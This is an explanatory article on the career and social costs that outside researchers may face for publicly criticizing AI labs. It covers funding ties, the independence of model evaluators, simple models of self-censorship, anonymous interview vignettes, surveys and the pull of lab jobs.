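# The career and social costs of publicly criticizing AI labs

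## Outside researchers, AI labs and three kinds of cost

AI labs are the companies that train leading general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some criticism of them comes from outside researchers, who study AI or AI policy and do not work for a lab when they make the criticism. They work at universities, nonprofits or organizations that test AI models, or for themselves. Many say they could lose a job, a grant, friends or their reputation for criticizing a lab in public. It is harder to establish whether this happens, because researchers can fear a punishment that would never come, or lose a grant for reasons unrelated to their criticism.

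A lab can fire its own staff but not outside researchers. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, who a spokesperson said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI could not dismiss the evaluators, who work for someone else. A lab can act against outsiders only indirectly, through money, access, the courts or other people. Former employees count as outsiders, even if a contract from their old job still limits what they can say.

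Many outside researchers and lab employees belong to the AI safety community, a network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and online forums concerned with severe risks from AI and centered mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, coworkers or lovers in the same office or at a lab. Other outside researchers, such as a linguistics professor in another city who studies chatbots, may have no such ties.

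### Who pays outside researchers

Governments and charities pay for most of the academic AI research that names a funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged money from industry and 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit money. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022. The industry figures are a lower bound on ties to companies, since acknowledgments record grants but not connections such as a professor's old job at Google. The data also end just as the commercial boom in chatbots began.

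*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a study of computer science faculty, used a broader definition of financial ties and found far more of them. It counted any grant or award from a large technology company, any funding from one during graduate school, and any past job at one. By that standard, 32 of the 33 faculty members with known funding sources had a tie. The figure leaves out everyone whose funding was unknown, and it treats a summer job long ago the same as a current grant that pays students. Neither study shows that anyone kept quiet.

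University researchers probably depend more on the models themselves. The publication Transformer reported that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. The top language models are closed to everyone but their developers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, although some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. Pay also draws researchers to industry, since the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

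Nonprofits have a narrower set of backers. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI act according to human values, so most organizations in the field turn to private donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, reports in *Our funding* that it received $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

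Coefficient's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and that, according to a spokesperson, the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that many team members have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants. A nonprofit researcher who is thinking of criticizing Anthropic may therefore worry about how her funder will react, whether or not it would actually object.

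Lab money may soon reach nonprofits much more directly. Anthropic went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also matches gifts of stock by its 5,300 employees, although KSL notes that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum post that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Transformer quoted the post in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

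Third-party evaluators, the organizations that test labs' models or investigate their incidents, feel the problem most sharply because they need the labs' cooperation to do the work at all. They have settled on different answers:

| Organization | Money from labs | What it still gets from labs |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none from AI companies, and no donations from employees of leading labs | Model access and a large free allowance of model use |
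| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a fair market fee, never contingent on results | Fees, but no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it | Payments from large labs |

METR presents its rule as one of the ways it keeps its research accurate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view, that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. METR's founder has openly acknowledged that this kind of independence has gaps. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she called the organization "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and listed free model access among them. At the time, METR still accepted some donations from individual lab employees, which it has since ruled out.

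Labs also set the terms of access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its work from inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks the problem extends beyond any one policy. He traces how staff move between labs, effective altruist charities and evaluators, and how investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an environmental auditor whose backers had made their money from the oil companies under audit. His test, borrowed from METR's policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially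 less trust in an assessment after learning of the conflict. This is a fair test of credibility, but Bak-Coleman deliberately sets aside individual conduct, and his map of connections contains no example of an evaluator who softened a finding.

### Anticipated costs, chosen costs and penalties

An anticipated cost is a loss that a researcher expects to suffer for criticizing a lab, whether or not it would happen. For example, a doctoral student might cut a paragraph about a lab from her blog post because she hopes to intern there next summer. She has censored herself by withholding a criticism she believes, even though the lab may never have heard of her.

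A chosen cost is a loss the critic accepts deliberately. For example, an engineer might turn down a well-paid lab job so he can keep writing freely about the company. The lost salary is real and may be large, but nobody imposed the loss on him.

A penalty is a loss that someone else imposes because of the criticism. For example, a lab might cancel a researcher's free access because she published a harsh report on its model. If the lab had closed the access program to everyone that week, she would have lost just as much, but the loss would not have been a penalty because her report didn't cause it.

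An AI lab can penalize a critic by refusing to hire her, withdrawing access, or going to court, and OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits are this kind of penalty from a lab. Peers can stop inviting her or decline to write papers with her. An employer or funder can let her contract lapse, perhaps only to stay on good terms with the lab. More than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue even when an evaluator's conclusions were unflattering to the company. Their requests show which penalties people in the field consider possible, but don't include a case of one.

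Donations are a borderline case. One forum commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." If a thousand lab employees each give to groups they like, a harsh critic could receive less money without anyone deciding to punish her. That loss is a penalty only to the extent that donors passed her over because of her criticism, and the motives of a thousand people are nearly impossible to check.

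### Why silence can be the sensible choice

The choice a potential critic faces fits into one line. Let p be the chance of a penalty, L the size of the loss, and b the benefit that she personally gets from speaking, which may be nothing grander than a clear conscience. She stays silent when

p × L > b.

She estimates both p and L herself, so an exaggerated rumor about what happens to critics silences her just as effectively as an accurate one would.

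Now suppose her criticism is correct, and that publishing it would lead a lab to fix a dangerous practice. Everyone at risk would gain, and their combined benefit, B, could be enormous. Her own share of it is tiny. The loss, on the other hand, does not get divided up: if someone cancels her contract, it is her contract. Whenever p × L falls between b and B, the criticism is worth making from everyone's point of view taken together and not worth making for the one person in a position to make it. Economists call this the problem of a public good, and it needs no villain. (It does need the criticism to be right. A careless accusation can leave everyone worse off, and then silence is no loss.)

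Criticizing labs is less risky in a group. A lab that wanted to retaliate against the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would have to single someone out or take on the whole list, which includes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some people are also more willing than others to take the risk. Bak-Coleman published his attack on the evaluators while he was applying for jobs, as he mentions in a footnote.

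*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models this choice more fully. Its main examples are states such as China and Russia, but the "authority" in the model can also be a corporation. Each person has a desired level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and decides how much of it to express. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level τ and punishes any it notices beyond that, with severity ψ. It notices an act of dissent of strength a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is its level of surveillance, so it is more likely to notice stronger dissent. The person's boldness, β, measures how much she minds holding back.

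If the punishment is the same for every offense, there is no point in going slightly over the line. The real choice is between saying everything and retreating to what the authority tolerates. Comparing the two payoffs, she says everything when

β(δ − τ) > ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ].

This is a more detailed version of the one-line rule. The left side is what she gains by not holding back, and the right side is the chance that the authority notices, multiplied by the punishment.

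The outcome changes if the punishment grows with the offense. When surveillance is imperfect, people with moderate complaints may voice them in full while those with the gravest complaints tone them down, because a stronger statement is more likely to be noticed and is punished more severely if it is. If the same holds for AI, the public record would understate the most serious criticisms. This is a conjecture from a model, and an outside researcher's situation differs in at least one important way. Several parties could punish her, they don't act together, and she has to guess what each will tolerate.

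In one of their results, an authority that tolerates no dissent, notices all of it and makes a credible enough threat never has to punish anybody, because everybody keeps quiet. No lab or funder has that much power, but one would expect a short list of punished critics both where critics are safe and where they are thoroughly frightened.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest kind of evidence is researchers' own statements that they fear the consequences of speaking or have held something back. Interviews about silence provide this kind of evidence, as does the former OpenAI employee who described the company's publication review to Transformer only anonymously, out of concern about professional retaliation. Such testimony is good evidence that people expect to suffer for speaking, and sometimes that they censor themselves, but it cannot show that anyone would have retaliated. It can also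 miss people who are too worried to talk to an interviewer, and it may include some who were indifferent but say they were afraid because it sounds better.

The next kind of cost is a loss that followed criticism but may have had another cause. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." The lack of a grant may be a penalty for criticism, or it may equally reflect the funder's doubt that the campaign will work. Timing alone can't show which explanation is right, and the two are hard to distinguish because the group's work is to oppose the labs' plans.

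A suspicious loss can be established as a penalty when the person responsible gives the criticism as the reason in an email, a contract clause, a court filing or a public statement. The published accounts of the OpenAI dismissals that CNBC reported do not meet this standard, because the company and the two employees give conflicting reasons. Even clear proof in one case does not show how often retaliation happens. And because people who retaliate have good reason not to write it down, a lack of documents is weak evidence of innocence.

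Measuring how common or how large the penalties are would require matching researchers who criticized a lab with similar researchers who stayed quiet, then comparing how the two groups fare in jobs, grants and access. Daymude and colleagues cite studies from other fields that use related methods. After the disclosure of US internet surveillance in June 2013, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately. Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted old posts and restricted their accounts after a new national security law. Because these studies compare behavior before and after a threat changed, they can detect silence that nobody would admit to. However, they don't measure what happens to people who speak, and the threat came from a state rather than a lab.

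A comparison of AI critics with their quiet colleagues would also be biased by how people decide whether to speak. Those who speak are disproportionately people with little to lose, such as a tenured professor with no interest in a lab job, and matching on age or publications would not remove that difference. If the critics do as well as their quiet colleagues, that is weak evidence about what would have happened to the graduate student who deleted her paragraph if she had kept it.

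## What researchers say about keeping quiet

The most detailed first-hand accounts of holding back are in *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of 23 short anonymous stories from Berkeley, California. In February 2023, a visitor there formally interviewed fewer than ten people about opinions they found hard to voice, and talked more casually with around 30. Most of them worked on AI alignment to some extent. The visitor posted the stories months later on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

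The vignettes come from conversations with about ten people. The author wrote them up from notes, removed identifying details, gave the characters mostly Shakespearean names and asked the interviewees whether each story kept the spirit of what they had meant. Some sent several rounds of corrections, while others barely commented. Because months had passed, they also told the author whether they still stood by what they had said. They endorsed 11 vignettes as strongly as before, six less strongly and three more strongly, and no longer endorsed the other three.

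### Doubts kept from friends

"Team Player" describes a man called Taurus who was skeptical when Anthropic received cloud computing from Google. He wondered whether the investment was good for the world and what Anthropic had promised its investors. He kept these concerns from his friends at the company because they might start to doubt that he was on their side, and because he didn't want them to feel that he thought badly of their employer. He also thought he might apply for a job at Anthropic in the coming years, and preferred to join before voicing concerns. By the time of publication, he endorsed this reasoning less strongly for friends, but still endorsed it for more distant acquaintances.

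"High Variance" is about Othello, whose friend Cassio works at a lab. Othello suspects that the effects of Cassio's work could range from insignificant to civilization-ending. He doesn't press the matter because telling a friend that he may be destroying the world would be unbearably awkward and might endanger the friendship, and because he isn't certain that he is right. The interviewee endorsed this story more strongly at publication than during the interview.

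"A Game of Diplomacy" describes Thurio, who used to do alignment research at an AI organization that may or may not have been a lab. He thinks management there was terrible, but when people ask, he only makes a mild remark about leadership. He doesn't want to make the place sound worse than it was. He also doesn't want people who still work there to hear that he has been bad-mouthing it, because alignment is a small field and he doubts he could find equally valuable work outside effective altruism.

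Nobody in these stories suffers a penalty. Taurus, Othello and Thurio describe harm they anticipate, and only Taurus and Thurio mention harm to their careers. All three are also talking about private conversation. It's reasonable to guess that someone who can't raise a doubt with a friend won't raise it in a blog post either, although some people find it easier to write about a company than to disagree with a friend in person.

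Some of this silence is ordinary caution rather than self-censorship, since Taurus and Othello are unsure what they believe. Taurus says that if he were certain his friends worked for a bad company, he wouldn't hesitate to tell them. Thurio softens his verdict partly to keep it accurate. Even if all three had felt completely safe, they might have said less than a confident critic would.

Several other vignettes describe silence that has little to do with labs:

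- Seyton avoids criticizing other people's alignment research because the arguments that follow are long and tiring.
- Aaron thinks effective altruism's community-building program may do more harm than good, but he used to work on it with a friend and doesn't want to trash the friend's efforts.
- William dislikes the futuristic visions he hears in Berkeley and says little, for fear of distracting people from more urgent dangers.
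- Brabantio keeps out of conversations about AI policy because stating one opinion would feel like declaring loyalty to a whole cluster of them.

A person with any of these motives would look, from outside, exactly like a person who was afraid of Anthropic.

The collection's title vignette shows how a researcher could lose opportunities without anyone deciding to punish him. Valentine happens to talk with an established professional, who invites him to an after-hours office party of a kind he hadn't known existed. There he meets several prominent alignment researchers, who give him ideas that may help his work. If researchers make useful contacts this way, a critic could miss out because fewer people thought to invite him, and he might never find out.

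The changes in endorsement suggest that career worries faded faster than social ones. The author classified six vignettes as self-censorship in professional contexts, and by publication the interviewees endorsed five of them less strongly. Of the five vignettes about social contexts, endorsement had weakened for only one and strengthened for two. This evidence is weak because the 23 stories came from about ten people, so one person who had a good year could account for several of the changes. The author also says that the two categories overlap. Weaker endorsement could mean that someone felt safer, or just that the original story now seemed exaggerated to them.

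*The Seeker's Game* can't show how common any of this is. The author picked some stories because they might be typical and others because they were surprising, and asked interviewees to describe a time when they had struggled to voice an opinion, which presumes they had. The author also filled some gaps with interpretation, and showing people a draft may have anchored their responses. The author disclosed all this and included a poll to find out how many readers recognized themselves. One commenter reported seeing, wondering about or experiencing things similar to "Team Player" and "High Variance." But the interviews took place more than three years before Anthropic's public offering, when a researcher who offended the company had much less money to lose.

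### Reports at second hand

In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, a blogger who writes as Brangus makes the broader claim that many people in AI safety consciously decide to criticize the leading labs less to stay on good terms with them. He says many have told him so. This can happen without any threat from a lab. It might make sense, he explains, because researchers who study how large models work benefit from access to those models, sometimes before release, and anyone who might one day work with a lab has a reason to protect the relationship.

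It is hard to know how much weight to give his account. He offers no names or numbers, and he thinks people who worry about AI are too fond of Anthropic, so friends who agree with him may be the most likely to confide in him. Still, he is describing a deliberate choice about public criticism of labs, which is closer to the question than anything in the Berkeley interviews. He also says he adjusts his own tone, sometimes praising Anthropic for a specific good decision partly because he wants its employees to see him as reasonable.

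Brangus also warns against reading silence as approval. He has heard well-respected friends complain that when they don't criticize someone publicly, people assume they are fans. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, written by a student, makes a related inference about effective altruists, asking why they are so friendly toward labs and why nobody publicly shames AI researchers every day. If Brangus is right, some of that apparent friendliness is tact, but some could also be sincere, since plenty of people in the AI safety community think Anthropic is doing useful work.

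In *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a LessWrong staff member describes moving to Berkeley, repeatedly hearing that people were holding back disagreements, criticisms and concerns, and being surprised every time. This account corroborates the reluctance to speak but doesn't link it to AI labs. It also suggests that people who work and socialize together can have very different ideas of how risky it is to speak up.

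Effective altruists may be more nervous about criticizing funders, leaders and one another's organizations than about criticizing labs. Those were the main subjects when members of the movement discussed on their own forum whom they find uncomfortable to criticize. There are few funders and they tend to agree, so upsetting one can feel like upsetting all of them. The same discussion included a counterexample from a blogger known for attacking effective altruism, who wrote that its members regularly send invitations to speak at their events. A researcher who keeps quiet about a lab may therefore be worried about her funder rather than the lab, and the funder may be more tolerant than she thinks.

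Signed admissions of holding back criticism of a lab are harder to find than anonymous ones. If a researcher wrote under her own name that she had kept quiet about Anthropic because she might apply there, she would more or less make the criticism public. She would also be telling a possible employer that she had put her job prospects ahead of candor.

Third-party evaluators have reason to be cautious because labs control their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says a lab can reasonably ask to review a report for sensitive information, but that overly restrictive review terms in a contract could discourage evaluators from raising concerns. Both papers are reasoning from incentives, and neither passage reports an evaluator who softened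 a conclusion.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed. A dispute about publication can be observed, so it's better evidence than a worry. It also shows that the evaluators were pushing to publish, which is roughly the opposite of self-censorship.

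Some of the apparent agreement in this literature comes from papers citing each other. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls on labs to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. It argues that account suspensions can have a chilling effect because researchers need the same access for their other work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) repeats that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, but it cites the 2024 paper for this, so the two papers are one piece of evidence rather than two.

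### Surveys that come close

We found no survey of outside researchers on whether they have withheld criticism of an AI lab. The existing surveys cover other groups or other topics.

A 2025 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research covers technology research in general. Nearly 70% of respondents reported threats to their safety or security, and 85% named funding as their most significant challenge, according to *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*. The report draws on interviews, surveys and case studies involving nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, according to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*. These figures describe what researchers have faced, so in one respect they are more useful than a survey about fear. But the 70% figure is very weak evidence of what would happen to someone who criticized OpenAI, because the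 threats came from political actors as well as the technology industry, and the researchers study everything from children's mental health to algorithmic bias. The coalition also exists to defend such researchers and calls its report a "call to arms."

*“Prestige Tax”*, a survey by the Institute for Classical Dialogue, asks junior AI safety researchers at organizations such as METR, Apollo and Redwood which questions, disagreements and criticisms they keep from their own bosses. No results seem to be available. The survey invitation cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin as finding that 85% of employees withheld important information from their supervisors out of fear of social consequences. If silence is that common in ordinary workplaces, a survey that found a high rate among AI researchers would need a comparison group to show that labs are unusual.

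AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers the demographics, personality traits and opinions of alignment researchers. Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025) describes a poll of 760 American political scientists, in which scholars reported avoiding certain research, teaching and outside communication during Donald Trump's second presidency. Both groups answered questionnaires, so a similar poll about AI labs looks feasible. It would have to ask whether respondents had a specific criticism they believed, whether they published it and, if not, whether fear, doubt or lack of time stopped them. Without the last question, Seyton and Taurus would give the same answers.

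Frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity. Political scientists sometimes get around this with a list experiment, which estimates how common a behavior is without requiring anyone to admit to it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have withheld a criticism of an AI lab because of what it might cost me." If the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.1, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30% of respondents have censored themselves.

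The method needs a lot of people. If each group has 200 members and the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 0.2, or 20 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then be compatible with anything from 10% to 50%. The field may be too small for a much more precise estimate.

### What a short list of penalties can tell

Even a perfect survey would measure only how afraid researchers are, not whether their fear is justified. Counting the critics who have been penalized doesn't answer that question either, because the number is likely to be small in both cases.

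Suppose 100 researchers each have a true and damaging criticism of a lab. Ninety of them need a job, a grant or model access that the lab or its allies could influence. The other ten are secure, perhaps because they have tenure. The ninety all expect to suffer for speaking and say nothing, so only the ten secure researchers publish.

If the fear is justified, an exposed critic might have a 50% chance of a penalty and a secure critic a 10% chance. If the fear is groundless, suppose that the chance is 1% for everyone. The two cases then compare as follows:

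| | Fear is justified | Fear is groundless |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who stay silent | 90 | 90 |
| Researchers who speak | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number of penalties | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no penalties at all | 35% | 90% |
| Expected penalties if all 100 spoke | 46 | 1 |

An outside observer sees ten critics and, most of the time, at most one penalty. The lab in the first column would punish nearly half of its critics if they all came forward, yet about a third of the time the observer sees no penalties.

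The absence of known penalties is still some evidence that the fear is groundless. Assuming every penalty becomes public, finding none is about 2.6 times as likely if the fear is groundless as if it is justified, so an observer who started with even odds should now put the chance that it is groundless at about 72%. If half of penalties stay hidden, which is plausible when the penalty is an unreturned email or a missing invitation, the figure drops to about 61%. A single proven penalty would be stronger evidence in the other direction. With every penalty public, finding exactly one is about four times as likely if the fear is justified, and the same observer should put the chance that it is justified at about 81%.

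Counting silent researchers doesn't help at all. A survey would find ninety frightened people in both columns, and they would be equally sincere.

Groundless fear can also last a long time, because the exposed researchers who could discover that it was groundless never test it. They see ten secure professors speak without harm and sensibly conclude that professors are safe. The public loses ninety true criticisms whether or not the danger is real, but the remedy differs. Good information about how critics have fared would free people from a groundless fear. If the information showed that the fear was justified, researchers would need protection, such as funding that a lab can't influence.

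Researchers whose criticism becomes public for reasons unrelated to how safe they felt would help show whether the fear is justified. Suppose a leak of private messages reveals what 20 of the ninety think of the lab, while the other 70's messages stay private. Suppose also that one in ten researchers loses a job or a grant in any given year. If the fear is groundless, both groups will have the same rate of losses after a year, about two of the 20 and seven of the 70. If the fear is justified, and half of the remaining 18 are penalized as well, the total will rise to about 11 of the 20 while the rate among the 70 stays the same, a difference large enough to notice even in so small a group.

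Without a leak, the next best evidence is what happens to people with something to lose who speak anyway, such as a doctoral student who criticizes a lab in the year she applies for jobs there. If each such critic had a 50% risk of being penalized, the chance that ten of them would all escape unharmed would be about one in a thousand. Ten unharmed critics would therefore be strong evidence against the most pessimistic view, but weaker than the calculation implies, since they may have spoken up because they had private reasons to think they would be fine.

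## The hope of a job at a lab

A researcher can start withholding criticism of a lab to protect her chances of a job there years before anyone offers her one. Suppose a doctoral student finds a serious error in one of Anthropic's safety reports and thinks she might apply there when she graduates. She can't take the criticism back once she publishes it, but if she waits, she can still publish it later. Waiting therefore looks sensible even if she thinks the company probably wouldn't mind, and the same reasoning applies a year later. The man in "Team Player," who wanted to join Anthropic before voicing his concerns, reasoned similarly.

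The hope of a job can keep people from criticizing a lab even if the lab does nothing to discourage them. If 100 people hope for five jobs, all 100 have a reason to be polite about the company, though it will hire only five of them. That would be true even if everyone who did the hiring welcomed disagreement, because applicants can't see that from outside.

People who hold back criticism in the hope of a job at a lab may stay quiet once they're hired, because they then have a salary and stock to protect. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI until September 2026, when he announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He may have waited until he had no job left to protect, or he may have only just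 made up his mind.

How much one lab's goodwill is worth depends on how many other labs might hire her. Suppose there are n labs, each would make her an offer with probability q, and they decide independently. If she offends one of them so badly that it would never hire her, her chance of getting at least one offer falls by

q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

The offended lab's refusal matters only if that lab would otherwise have hired her, which has probability q, and all the other labs turn her down, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ if there are n labs. If q is 20%, for illustration, the refusal lowers her chance of a job at a lab by 20 percentage points when there is one lab, about 8 when there are five, and only 0.3 when there are twenty. An accountant who insults one bank can work for another, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs.

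Many safety researchers have even fewer possible employers, because they would not work at every lab. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he felt more comfortable going to Anthropic than to some of its competitors. He also discussed the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, and that this could affect people's willingness to speak out against the company in particular. He called the broader worry real and said he was mostly just accepting that he would add to it.

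### How strong the pull is

Industry as a whole isn't taking a growing share of new AI researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, while the share going to industry stayed flat. It also says that all of the growth went to academia, reversing a decade-long trend. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a flat share of a larger total would mean more graduates in industry too. If the number entering industry had stayed the same instead, industry's share would have fallen by nearly a fifth. On either reading, industry's share did not grow. But "industry" covers every company that hires AI PhDs, not just the leading labs, and the data end two years before Anthropic went public.

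Pay at the labs is much higher than in the rest of the field. In late 2025, a commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. The figure is unofficial, and its real value depends on the share price, since stock makes up a large part of pay at labs. The same commenter noted that Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee earned about $184,000 in 2023, according to a public tax filing. Carlsmith could have earned more than that, because Open Philanthropy also employs many people through a separate company that doesn't file the form, but the figure is a useful indication of what a senior person at a wealthy nonprofit might make.

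People at the start of their careers earn far less than that. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with senior mentors, pays $1,250 a week, equivalent to $65,000 a year. It also provides meals and housing or money toward housing.

Even people who intend to give their money away have a reason to want the higher salary. An Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that the company matched stock donations by relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity, and by later employees one to one, on up to a quarter. Carlsmith considered refusing equity, because an employee who owns stock loses money when the company puts safety ahead of sales, but he decided to accept it for the time being. Besides donations,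 he mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children.

Labs offer other things that a nonprofit can't easily match. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists access to the most advanced models, computing power and infrastructure, which make some kinds of safety research much easier. Labs also offer status. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who owns stock in the company thought the stock's value had a tiny influence on their judgment compared with their social environment, their stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know. Another commenter pointed out that people are not reliable judges of their own biases. But if the employee is right, comparing salaries understates what a hopeful applicant stands to lose.

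MATS gives a sense of how many people hope for a job at a lab. It says in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the organizations that have hired them, alongside the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR, Redwood Research and many smaller nonprofits, but doesn't say how many people each one hired. Three of the 13 alumni whose testimonials appear on the page work at Anthropic, and none works at another lab. MATS presumably picked the testimonials to attract applicants, so they aren't a representative sample, but they suggest what applicants find attractive.

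An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey estimates how many alumni work at leading labs, but it also places nearly all of the same people at AI safety organizations, so the categories must overlap and the estimate can't be trusted. The survey is more useful on how alumni think the program helped them. Thirty-two respondents credited the program with improving their skills, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

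Those mentors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. A young researcher may therefore need a lab employee's good opinion long before she applies to a lab, and even if she never does. Marius Hobbhahn had a mentor from Anthropic at MATS and went on to co-found the evaluator Apollo Research. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 program. Many of those who didn't get in will presumably try again somewhere, and they have as much reason to be careful about criticizing labs as those who did.

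### What a small risk is worth

These figures can go into the earlier rule that a researcher stays silent when p × L is greater than b, her personal benefit from speaking. Here L is the value of the job to her, and p is the number of percentage points by which her criticism lowers her chance of an offer.

Suppose she would earn $184,000 a year at a nonprofit or $550,000 at a lab, and would stay at the lab for three years. Then L is 3 × $366,000, or about $1.1 million before tax. Suppose also that a clear conscience and the respect of a few colleagues are worth $20,000 to her, and that she has a 30% chance of an offer if she keeps quiet. The probabilities and the $20,000 are illustrative.

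| Chance of an offer if she speaks | Fall in percentage points | Expected loss | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1 | $11,000 | Speak |
| 25% | 5 | $55,000 | Stay silent |
| 10% | 20 | $220,000 | Stay silent |

She changes her mind at a fall of about 1.8 points, so she would have to be confident that the criticism would hurt her in fewer than one application in fifty. Nobody could know that. She doesn't know who will read her application, whether that person will have seen her blog post, or whether they will agree with it. A researcher who believes that labs generally tolerate criticism could still reasonably decide not to risk it.

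The result depends heavily on how much she wants the job. If she expected to stay for only one year, L would be $366,000 and a five-point fall would cost her about $18,000, so she would speak. If she were only 50% likely to take the job, each expected loss in the table would halve. For someone who wouldn't work at a lab at any salary, L is zero, so there is no hiring risk. Speaking could also leave someone better off, since some organizations pay people to criticize labs.

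The calculation exaggerates the value of silence in another way, by assuming that the lab will learn her opinion only if she publishes it. An interviewer may well ask what she thinks of the company's approach to safety. If the lab rejects people who hold her view, keeping quiet in public will help only if she is willing to keep quiet in the interview too. Not publishing does spare her the further harm to her chances from having embarrassed the company publicly.

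### Why a refusal would leave little trace

There seems to be no publicly known case of an AI lab refusing, withdrawing or blocking an outside researcher's job because the researcher had criticized the lab. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because criticism would be unusually hard to detect as the reason for a hiring decision.

Employers turn down most applicants and rarely explain why. A manager who disliked an applicant's blog post wouldn't need to write that down or even admit it to himself. He might decide, perhaps rightly, that the post showed poor judgment, and sincerely believe he was rejecting her for that. A recruiter who would have invited her to apply might write to someone else instead, and she would never learn that there had been a job. If she did suspect that the post was the reason, she would hesitate to say so in public, since she might want to apply again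 and would sound like a sore loser.

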